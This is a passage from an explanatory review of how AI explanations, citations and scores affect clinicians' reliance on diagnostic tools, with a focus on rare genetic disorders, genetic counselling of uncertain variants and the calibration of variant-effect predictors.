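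Step-by-step reasoning had its clearest advantage over the brief answer when the diagnosis was right but the explanation contained mistakes. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of these diagnoses, slightly more than when the explanation was correct. If they had been checking each step, the mistakes should have led them to reject some of the diagnoses. All these comparisons are imperfect because the cases in each row differ between formats, but they fit a simpler account, that a full explanation made radiologists more willing to accept a diagnosis that happened to be right.

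The list did badly for a different reason. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the correct diagnosis was second. Radiologists still chose the wrong first diagnosis most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

### Citations and two measures of reliance

A tool can also support its answer with references, as DeepRare does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 physicians in dermatology used CORA, an LLM system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, giving 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They judged whether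 each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their mistakes and made 23 new ones.

Chanda and colleagues also used two measures of appropriate reliance, each of which counts only cases where the physician and the AI disagreed and one of them was right:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the AI's answer.
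- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept their own answer.

Ideally both would be 100%. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, an extreme form of automation bias. Someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician switched in 110 of these, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician did not switch in 31 of these, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. Overall, the physicians told good advice from bad, though far from perfectly.

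The picture changes when the decisions are divided by what the physicians thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they saw support for a wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 cases when they saw no support.

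The study cannot establish that the citations caused this, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomise the citations or include a group that saw none. The physicians rated the support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already unsure might have been more willing both to find support in a passage and to change the answer, which would produce the same table even if the passages had no influence. The 34.8% comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The researchers call their estimates of harm imprecise and observational. They propose pairing both right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or merely share its topic.

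The physicians had good reason to take notice of the citations. In 144 cases, a physician and CORA disagreed, only one of them was right, and a citation seemed to support CORA's answer. CORA was right in 121 of those cases. Physicians missed more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They passed up 61 correct suggestions and replaced a correct answer of their own with a wrong suggestion 17 times. But a wrong answer that seems well supported may be harder to catch later.

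A common remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this as good practice, with the AI's output treated as one item of evidence. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study committed to an answer first, but still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Training may not be enough either, since Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had been taught about AI. However, the review rates the evidence of harm as weak because it comes from single or limited studies.

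### Earlier experiments with marked images

Before LLMs could write a convincing argument, most explanations of medical AI were marks on an image. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such marks could protect clinicians from a biased model. The study surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2022 and early 2023, and randomly assigned about half of them to see explanations. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

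Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports how this changed:

| Type of AI model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The researchers had made the bias easy to see. Some marked images showed that the model was responding to low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with the diagnosis, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model, but the explanations seemed to make no difference. Perhaps the clinicians saw the marks but did not realise they were a warning, since a mark on a bone does not indicate that the bone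 is irrelevant.

Saliency maps add little even for specialists using an ordinary model. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the map was not significant.

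Other experiments compared one type of explanation with another. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, most of them still in training, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis (a feature-based explanation). Others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease (a prototype-based explanation). Expert radiologists had created both kinds to imitate a good AI system.

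When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, the rates were only 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians with boxes also followed the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes made good advice more effective but did not make bad advice easier to reject, much like step-by-step reasoning compared with a brief answer. Every group received explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

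In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's advice came with written explanations, saliency maps, both or neither. Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance on the AI, and adding a saliency map reduced it.

Three expert radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Mostly correct explanations helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and its highly rated explanation led participants to agree. In many of DeepRare's failures, true statements similarly supported the wrong disorder.

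### What could explain the disagreement?

Studies in this field often conflict. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of them on explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that explanations improved understanding and accuracy, while 22 found that some styles of explanation added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. Some reported both. Four differences between the experiments could explain much of the conflict, but researchers have tested some more thoroughly than others.

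Readers may benefit only if they can check the stated features in the case before them. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They had 56 medical students and doctors look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong on six. Half of the participants could open a card showing which part of the X-ray to inspect and what to look for, but giving no further verdict.

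When the advice was wrong, participants who had the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray about 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for those without it, and spent almost a second longer on the X-ray. But they rejected only 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% without the card. That is about 9 more rejections out of 168, which Han and colleagues do not treat as evidence of better diagnosis. So a checkable explanation can make people look again, but researchers have not yet shown that this leads them to the right answer.

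Expertise may also explain why results differ. Written explanations caused over-reliance in the study by Kayser and colleagues, who deliberately recruited people who were not specialist radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues found no such effect among radiologists, at least when the AI gave a single diagnosis. But the two experiments also used different AI systems, cases and explanations.

Comparisons within a single experiment give a less clear answer. In the experiment with 220 physicians, radiologists gained more from boxes than from comparison images only when the AI expressed low confidence, while other physicians did so only when it expressed high confidence. Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar results for general and specialised radiologists. Everyone in their study knew the field, so it cannot show how the reasoning would affect someone unfamiliar with it.

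None of these experiments varied time pressure while keeping the explanations the same. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper limit on time, which probably gave participants the best chance of benefiting from a 190-word explanation. A busy clinician might read only the diagnosis, or take the length of the text as a sign of quality. Testing these guesses would require giving the same explanations to doctors with more and less time.

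Researchers have tested the effect of an AI's reliability, though only in a small study with easy cases. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung disease with a more reliable and a less reliable AI. Each explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Doctors were slower with the less reliable AI, especially when the explanation was a decision tree. In that format, they took 107 seconds per case, compared with 79 with the more reliable AI. They may have checked the less reliable AI's advice more carefully.

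Accuracy ranged from 95.5% to 97.3% across the four formats, with no significant difference between them. The doctors had just three diagnoses to choose from and were nearly always right, so no format could have helped much. They trusted highlighted text most, and more of them preferred it than any other format, so trust was a poor measure of whether an explanation improved accuracy. Yet of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports.

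The AI's error rate matters for a mathematical reason too, because the same habit can help with one tool and harm with another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a supportive citation really does change behaviour as much as the table for CORA suggests. Consider 100 cases where the doctor and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

| Cases where the AI is the one that is right | Doctors right at the end with supportive citations | Doctors right at the end without them |
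|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 68 | 46 |
| 40 of 100 | 52 | 69 |

The two habits do equally well when the AI is right in about 57 of the 100 disagreements. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the AI was right in 78% of disagreements. The relevant figure is therefore how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the clinician, not its overall accuracy. A tool that is right 90% of the time could still be wrong in most of its disagreements with an excellent specialist. A persuasive display would then make that specialist less accurate, though it might help a beginner.

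### What carries over to genetics

A radiologist who reads that a scan shows masses in the liver can check the scan and knows which diseases cause such masses. A paediatrician who reads that joined eyebrows and a small head suggest Cornelia de Lange syndrome can check the child for those features. But a paediatrician who has never seen the syndrome, or the *CTCF* disorder that resembles it, cannot judge from experience which fits better. A card like the one Han and colleagues tested would help with checking the features but not with choosing between the disorders.

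The radiology cases were also unlike those that geneticists find hardest. Spitzer and colleagues excluded diagnoses so rare they were known only from case reports, and textbook knowledge was enough to solve 80% of the cases they kept. Their result should carry over best to experienced clinical geneticists considering a well-known syndrome, though no trial has tested written reasoning on these geneticists. Sümer and colleagues' small study of geneticists tested saliency maps and found no benefit, which matches the results for neurosurgeons and for biased models.

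Measures of reliance work less well for rarer disorders. Relative self-reliance counts only cases where the clinician was right before seeing the AI's answer. Physicians in the RaDaR trial were right about one time in eight, so a similar trial would have very few such cases to count. The measure also leaves out most of the danger, which is that a clinician who has no diagnosis will accept a wrong one. A trial in genetics should therefore also record whether clinicians hold back from a wrong suggestion. Ordering exome sequencing instead of a test for one gene, for example, would be a good decision even if they never thought of the right disorder.

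The poor result for lists should also be interpreted with care. DeepRare's output, five disorders with an argument for each, looks much like the format that helped radiologists least. If geneticists also tend to settle on the first item, the arguments for the other four will do little good. But Spitzer and colleagues scored only the final diagnosis. In genetics, a list can help a clinician choose a test that covers all five disorders, which the clinician can do well without knowing which one is correct.

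Searching the literature can improve an AI's answer even if the references mislead some readers. It raised the accuracy of Chanda and colleagues' test models by up to 26 percentage points on recent case reports of genetic and rare skin diseases. A developer could keep the search and change what clinicians see. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a tool should indicate whether a source establishes the answer or only concerns the same subject. For Cornelia de Lange syndrome, the tool would distinguish a paper that describes the typical eyebrows from one that explains how to tell the syndrome from the *CTCF* disorder.

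## What must an explanation do for patients and families in genetic counselling?

A geneticist can often catch an AI's wrong suggestion with another test, but a couple who end a pregnancy because of it cannot undo the decision. Genetic counsellors help families adapt to a finding and support such decisions without steering them, so they have to explain what is unknown as carefully as what is known.

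### One suggestion and one uncertain variant

Suppose the mother of the four-year-old whom the app scored at 89% for Noonan syndrome is now ten weeks pregnant. The parents want to know whether the baby could have the same condition. A laboratory sequences the child's genes for Noonan syndrome and finds no variant known to cause it, only a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) in the gene *LZTR1*, which means nobody knows whether it is harmful.

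Uncertain results are common. *Genetic Testing in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* cites studies in which exome sequencing found uncertain variants in 25.3% to 86% of patients, depending partly on what laboratories choose to report.

Even if the app names the right syndrome, the parents can't answer their question from the name alone, because Noonan syndrome caused by *LZTR1* can be dominant (one altered copy of the gene is enough) or recessive (both copies must be altered).

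| What may be true | Chance that the next child is affected |
|---|---|
| The variant causes the syndrome and arose for the first time in this child | About 1% or less |
| The variant causes the syndrome and one parent carries it | 50% chance of inheriting it |
| The child has the recessive form, and the test missed a second variant | 25% |
| The variant is harmless | Unknown until someone finds the real cause |

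The child's face cannot show which row is correct, so a perfect account of how the app reached 89% would not help these parents, but testing them both might. *SCN4A Channelopathies*, a review of inherited muscle disorders, makes the general point that counsellors must work out the recurrence risk of a recessive disease from the parents' genotypes.

A prenatal test could show whether the fetus has the *LZTR1* variant, but not whether the variant does any harm. *Precision Medicine in Pediatric Nephrology* warns that an uncertain variant should not guide treatment on its own. That caution applies even more to a decision about ending a pregnancy.

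### How a hypothesis comes to sound like a diagnosis

An LLM might summarise the case by writing that the child's widely spaced eyes, drooping eyelids and heart murmur are typical of Noonan syndrome, and that sequencing found a rare variant in a known Noonan gene. Both statements are true, and most parents would take them as a diagnosis.

But the laboratory looked only at Noonan genes, so any variant it found had to be in one. Rare variants are also plentiful. According to *Germline genomic testing to assess the suitability of stem cell donors*, a genome contains around 100,000 very rare variants, and each person has around 50 that the literature has described as disease-causing.

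An unclear DNA result may even weaken the case for the syndrome. Of 100 children with a score of 89%, 89 have Noonan syndrome. Suppose sequencing finds a clearly harmful variant in 80% (an invented figure) of those 89. That leaves about 18 children with the syndrome and 11 without it who have no clear result, so the probability of Noonan syndrome among them is about 62%. If harmless uncertain variants are equally common in children with and without the syndrome, finding one doesn't raise that probability.

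A counsellor could tell the parents something like this:

> "A computer program compared your child's photograph with pictures of children who have known conditions and suggested Noonan syndrome, without showing why. The geneticist who examined your child thinks the syndrome is possible because of the heart murmur, short height and drooping eyelids, but other conditions can cause these too. The DNA test has not confirmed it, but we found a change in one gene and don't know whether it matters. We can't yet tell you the chance for your next baby, but testing both of you may help."

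This separates the program's suggestion from the geneticist's reasons and shows who checked what. The counsellor should add that the laboratory may reclassify the variant. *Precision Care for Hereditary Urologic Cancers* offers the wording "We'll update you if meanings change."

The counsellor also has to describe the syndrome without steering the family's decision. An explanation written to justify a diagnosis lists the features that fit, but parents considering a pregnancy need to know the full range of severity, which for Noonan syndrome runs from barely noticeable features to serious heart disease. The way a risk is worded can also influence them. "A 25% chance of being affected" and "a 75% chance of being unaffected" mean the same thing, and giving both is fairer than choosing one.

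Parents should hear before the test that the result may be uncertain. *Couples experiences of receiving uncertain results following prenatal microarray or exome sequencing*, a systematic review, includes a study that interviewed 12 women and 12 partners after prenatal testing. Those who received uncertain results felt numb and dazed, and had not known that such results were possible. In another study in the review, parents were relieved to learn that one of them carried the same variant, because that parent was reasonably healthy. In the Noonan case this relief could be misplaced, because carrier parents would be expected to be healthy if the inheritance is recessive.

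Families can read too much into an uncertain variant even when no AI is involved. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinical providers' experiences with returning results from genomic sequencing* said many families took such results calmly, especially after years of inconclusive tests. But some found it hard to accept that the variant might not be the cause, and others over-interpreted it. In *Tension between the need for certainty and numerous uncertainties*, a German focus-group study of newborn screening, several health professionals opposed reporting uncertain variants at all, partly because of the distress to parents. Their argument is weaker for a child who already has symptoms, because testing the parents may settle whether the variant is the cause.

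### Lay trust and physicians' ratings

Families often have to judge an AI's answer without a counsellor's help. Afolabi and colleagues, whose tests of hints and deleted reasons were described earlier, also examined whether lay people trust the answers that physicians rate highly. They had three LLMs give short answers to 30 questions from an online forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

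The table shows how closely lay ratings of trustworthiness followed each of the physicians' ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Physicians' rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 0.502 | 0.109 | 0.449 |
| Medical accuracy | 0.030 | 0.116 | 0.474 |
| Completeness | 0.076 | −0.022 | 0.223 |
| Appropriate urgency | 0.185 | −0.020 | 0.196 |
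| Potential harm | −0.338 | −0.007 | −0.138 |

Only three of these correlations were statistically significant: logical consistency for ChatGPT and Gemini, and accuracy for Gemini. Lay people thus tended to trust ChatGPT's answers more when they were more logical, but not when they were more accurate. A neat chain of reasoning could therefore lead people to trust a wrong answer, because a logical argument can start from a false assumption.

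The evidence is thin, however. With 30 answers per model, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.33 and 0.39 could have produced ChatGPT's 0.030. The raters also disagreed with each other so much that even a perfect relationship between accuracy and trust would have appeared as a correlation of only about 0.5. Gemini's 0.474 is therefore close to the highest result the study could have found.

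On average, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate than Gemini's (4.03 against 3.49) and much more complete (4.19 against 2.98). But lay people trusted the two almost equally (3.98 against 3.83) and found Gemini's easier to understand. A full explanation of an uncertain variant may likewise be harder to follow than a misleadingly simple one.

None of the physicians worked in genetics, and the answers gave short advice rather than reasoning from features to a disorder. The physicians judged the quality of the answers but could not tell whether the models' stated reasons reflected how the models reached those answers.

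### LLMs and chatbots as counsellors

The most detailed recent test of LLMs in counselling concerns thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder in which the body makes too little of one of haemoglobin's protein chains. The α form involves the α-globin genes, of which people normally have four, two on each copy of chromosome 16. An explanation that both parents lack two of these genes can be true but omit the fact that matters most, which is whether each parent's missing genes are on the same copy. If they are for both parents, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting no α-globin genes, which is usually fatal before or soon after birth. If one parent instead lacks one gene on each copy, that parent always passes on a working gene, and the chance is practically zero.

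In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs the records of 150 real couples from a Chinese hospital. Senior counsellors scored the answers on eight measures. Three of the four models interpreted laboratory reports about as well as two human experts. All four did worse than the experts at estimating risk, predicting how a child would be affected and recommending what to do.

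The scorers found 145 severe errors in 4,800 assessments, about 3%, and none in the experts' answers. Every severe error involved α-thalassaemia, alone or combined with the β form. More than half were in predicting how a child would be affected, and 28% were in estimating risk. Zhong and colleagues point out that these two tasks determine whether a couple is offered invasive prenatal testing, and that mistakes can have irreversible consequences. ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking made 6 of the severe errors and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 61. The scorers could see which model had produced each answer, which may have influenced them.

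The models tested in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* also made mistakes with probability. They answered structured genetics questions almost perfectly, but their errors were concentrated in questions about evolving science and questions that required updating a probability with new evidence. For example, a woman may have a 50% chance of carrying a disorder that affects half of a carrier's sons. If she has three unaffected sons, her chance of being a carrier falls to one in nine, and the risk to her next son is about 6%, not 25%. On the hardest questions, models from different companies gave the same wrong answers, so a family that checks one chatbot against another may not catch a mistake.

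Counsellors are wary of letting chatbots disclose results. In the survey by Daley and colleagues, 41% of respondents were confident that a chatbot could collect a family history, but only 2.5% were confident that it could disclose a positive result or an uncertain variant. Their most common concern, named by 86%, was that they could not assess whether the patient had understood the chatbot. Few had used such a chatbot, so these answers mostly reflect expectations.

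Misunderstandings occur with or without chatbots. *Parents' understanding of genome and exome sequencing for pediatric health conditions*, a systematic review, found that many parents understood their child's results well, but some thought that a negative result ruled out a genetic cause or any risk to future children. A counsellor can catch such misunderstandings by asking parents to explain the result in their own words.

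Developers are nevertheless building chatbots for this purpose. *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results* describes one, based on GPT-4, for people in South Carolina who learn they have a hereditary risk of cancer or high cholesterol. Its developers had experts rate its answers, which can show whether an answer is correct but not whether the reader understood it or was frightened by it. No published study appears to have measured distress in families who learned about an uncertain variant from an LLM.

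### Accuracy or explanation?

Some people would give up an explanation for a more accurate answer. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. The 36 jurors spent five days hearing experts and discussing three imaginary systems. One gave a full explanation but was less accurate than human experts, one was as accurate as the experts and gave a partial explanation, and one was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation.

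The most accurate system was chosen by 31 jurors for diagnosing strokes and 33 for matching donor kidneys to patients, but by only 9 for recruitment and 8 for criminal justice. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not the order in which the balls came up.

A much larger survey seems to contradict the juries. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries. Of those who answered the relevant question, 70% preferred an AI they could understand to a more accurate one they could not. But they were choosing between "high" accuracy with an explanation and "higher" accuracy without one, and were not told how large the difference was. The jurors knew that the fully explained system would do worse than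 a human expert. People may be less likely to choose an explanation once they know how much accuracy they would lose.

Things other than explanations also reassure patients. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between imaginary visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed specialists than if it did worse than a general practitioner. Having a clinician present added 18.4 points, and FDA approval added 11.1. The experiment did not offer explanations, so it can't show how their effect would have compared with these.

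These preferences may not carry over to genetics. A stroke patient needs treatment within hours, while parents may have weeks or years to consider another pregnancy. The jurors who wanted some explanation in the medical scenarios thought it could help patients prevent another stroke or improve their chances of receiving a kidney. Learning the cause of a child's condition can similarly help parents plan a family.

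### What informed consent requires

Consent is informed only if people understand enough to make the decision their own. One view is that parents therefore need reasons they can follow. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Pediatric Rare Diseases* warns that families may find life-altering AI recommendations hard to interpret or contest, and notes that parents are deciding for a child.

Reasons also let parents contribute what they know. If the father hears that drooping eyelids suggest Noonan syndrome, he might mention that his own eyelids have always drooped. The drooping could be a harmless family trait, or the father could have a mild, undiagnosed form of the syndrome, in which case the risk to the next baby is 50%. But he would say the same thing if the geneticist gave the reason, so the conversation doesn't depend on the app providing one.

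The other view is that, to consent, patients need only be told honestly how reliable the AI is and who checked its result. People agree to blood tests without understanding the chemistry. In *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, an interview study in heart care, one patient wanted assurance that the technology worked and that somebody had certified it. Another didn't mind how the doctors reached the result. A clinician quoted in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* said that explaining things to patients usually made them more anxious.

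Disclosure is difficult when the disorder is rare, because there may be no reliability figure that fits the family. The parents in the Noonan case could truthfully be told that the app is right for 89% of children with the same score. That figure would mislead them, because it describes children who have not yet had sequencing, and their child's test has already failed to confirm the syndrome.

Parents deciding about amniocentesis need to know what the variant might mean, where the risk figures come from and what the test cannot show, whatever the law entitles them to. A counsellor can explain this without knowing how the network analysed the photograph. If the laboratory had found a variant known to cause Noonan syndrome, the app's reasons would hardly matter. With only an uncertain variant, the app's suggestion still matters, so the counsellor needs to know at least what information it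 used. Otherwise, she might count the heart murmur as separate evidence when the app had already included it. If nobody can say how reliable the suggestion is after an inconclusive DNA test, the parents should be told so before they decide.

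## Can a tool be used safely without showing its reasoning?

If a tool's record shows how often its suggestions are right, a clinician may not need to know how it reached them. Opponents of requiring tools to show their reasoning generally want developers to prove that the tools work instead. Laboratories that interpret DNA already accept some software on that basis.

### The case for testing instead of explaining

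Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Some convincing theories, on the other hand, have led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Some philosophers conclude that medicine should judge software by its results, as it judges drugs, and that if doctors choose a less accurate tool because it shows its reasoning, some patients will miss out on a correct diagnosis.

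Other critics object to the explanations themselves. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. Babic, Gerke and colleagues explain why in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They criticise designs in which an opaque model gives the answer and a simpler model, trained to imitate it, supplies the explanation. The imitation is never perfect, so its reasons may not be the real ones, and a doctor who reads them gains only "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation.

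A requirement to show reasoning would limit which models developers could sell. Babic and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy most for images and genetic sequences. They would rather have regulators demand well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and let clinicians rerun a tool with different inputs. For example, a paediatrician could upload three photographs of the same child to the Noonan app. If the scores were 89%, 86% and 31%, the paediatrician would have good reason to doubt the first answer.

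Babic and colleagues think software could earn trust the way approved drugs do, since many physicians trust a drug without knowing the details of its trials. But that requires someone to run the trials. Babic and colleagues also report that most medical AI devices the FDA had cleared by 2021 only had to be substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which doesn't usually require a clinical trial.

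### Replies to the critics

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand how a tool behaves, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. The evidence is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning seemed to help radiologists, but saliency maps did not measurably help geneticists.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepted the criticism of added explanations but argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can interpret by design. Rudin said such models are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. Lists of HPO terms are this kind of data. In one comparison on RareBench, LIRICAL, which displays its whole calculation, ranked the correct diagnosis first more often than any LLM tested. Rudin's argument is weaker for photographs and doctors'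 notes. RaDaR lost almost half its accuracy on the Peking Union records when it had only the phenotype.

Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin about some uses. If software allocated scarce dialysis machines, they would accept lower accuracy to have rules that everyone could see in advance. They think diagnosis is different because the patient mainly needs the right answer.

Another objection is that an accurate answer does no good until a clinician acts on it. Clinicians might misread or ignore a tool that doesn't show its reasoning, so patients could be better off with a less accurate tool that clinicians understand. Testing the software alone is not enough to find out, but a trial could measure what happens to patients when clinicians use each tool.

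Explanations can also reveal what to test. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that care, but using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Defenders of testing rightly answer that nobody should use a model for a decision on which it has not been tested, but a developer who can see how the model treats asthma is more likely to notice the danger.

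The most serious problem for genetics is that rare disorders have too few patients to test a tool well. If a tool correctly diagnoses all five known patients with a disorder, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 48% to 100%. If it correctly diagnosed 100 out of 100, the interval would start at 96%. A drug trial usually tests one treatment for one condition, but a rare-disease tool chooses among thousands of disorders, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on any one of them.

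An explanation doesn't solve this problem, because it draws on the same few patients. But displaying "seizures in 2 of 2 patients" would at least show the clinician how weak the evidence is.

### Scores without reasons

Variant-effect predictors are programs that estimate whether a DNA variant is harmful. Many assess missense variants, which change a single building block of a protein. REVEL, a widely used predictor, combines the results of other programs into a score between 0 and 1, but it doesn't describe what the variant does to the protein.

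Laboratories can use this score because ClinGen, an American-led consortium that develops standards for interpreting genes and variants, has recommended how much weight to give it. Under 2015 guidelines from the ACMG and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a laboratory collects evidence about a variant from families, population databases, experiments and software. It grades each item as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, then places the variant in one of five classes from benign to pathogenic. Originally, software predictions could receive only the lowest grade, and only if the predictions from all the programs a laboratory used agreed.

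Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, replaced that rule with measurements for 13 predictors:

1. They took 11,834 variants that laboratories had already classified, leaving out those known to have been in the predictors' training data.
2. For each score, they examined variants with similar scores and calculated how much more common such scores were among harmful variants than among harmless ones.
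3. They converted these likelihood ratios into score ranges, using the cautious end of the margin of error.
4. They checked the ranges on 9,114 variants from a later version of the database.

The result for REVEL looks like this:

| REVEL score | What it counts as | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.932 or more | Strong evidence of harm | +4 |
| 0.773 to 0.931 | Moderate evidence of harm | +2 |
| 0.644 to 0.772 | Supporting evidence of harm | +1 |
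| 0.291 to 0.643 | No evidence either way | 0 |
| 0.184 to 0.290 | Supporting evidence that the variant is harmless | −1 |
| 0.183 or less | Moderate or stronger evidence that the variant is harmless | −2 or lower |

The calibration showed that some developers' cut-offs were badly wrong. CADD, another common predictor, had a recommended cut-off of 20 for harmful variants. Pejaver and colleagues found that a score of 20 reduces the odds that a variant is harmful to about a sixth of their previous value. The cut-off labelled 65% of rare missense variants in a population database as damaging, although the researchers estimated that only about 4.4% were pathogenic.

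Newer programs had the same problem. In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, whose developers call a variant "likely pathogenic" above a score of 0.564. They found that a score must reach 0.792 to count as even supporting evidence that a variant is pathogenic, and 0.990 to count as strong evidence. The researchers discovered that the developers' threshold was too low by comparing AlphaMissense's scores with variants whose effects were already known. An explanation of how the program scored a variant would not have revealed this.

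*Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people with rare disease and found that the new ranges labeled a median of one variant per person as strongly suspicious, though some people had feared they would label too many. In Toronto, Dubé, Kim and colleagues used the calibrated scores to reassess uncertain variants from clinical tests (*Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, 2026).

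### From a score to 90%

A 2018 model by Tavtigian and colleagues turns the guidelines' grades of evidence into multipliers. Very strong evidence multiplies the odds that a variant is harmful by 350, and the multiplier for each lower grade is the square root of the one above it: 18.7 for strong evidence, 4.33 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting (Laner 2026, talk).

The child with possible Noonan syndrome has an uncertain variant in *LZTR1*. Suppose that it is a missense variant with a REVEL score of 0.95, which counts as strong evidence. Suppose also that neither parent carries it, and the laboratory counts this as moderate evidence. The model starts from a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9:

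1/9 × 18.7 × 4.33 ≈ 9

Odds of 9 to 1 equal a probability of 90%, the usual threshold for "likely pathogenic". The REVEL score alone would have given about 68%, so the variant would have remained uncertain.

Laboratories can do the same calculation by adding points, each of which multiplies the odds by 2.08. Strong evidence is worth four points and moderate evidence two. Teaching slides from the Mayo Foundation (2026) list six to nine points as likely pathogenic and ten or more as pathogenic, which corresponds to a probability above 99%.

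These percentages are less firmly grounded than they look. Experts set the guidelines' rules by consensus, and Tavtigian and colleagues then chose multipliers to fit them. The 10% starting point reflects clinical experience. Pejaver and colleagues estimated it at 4.4% instead, so they needed larger multipliers, 33.5 for strong evidence and 5.79 for moderate, for the same combination to reach 90%.

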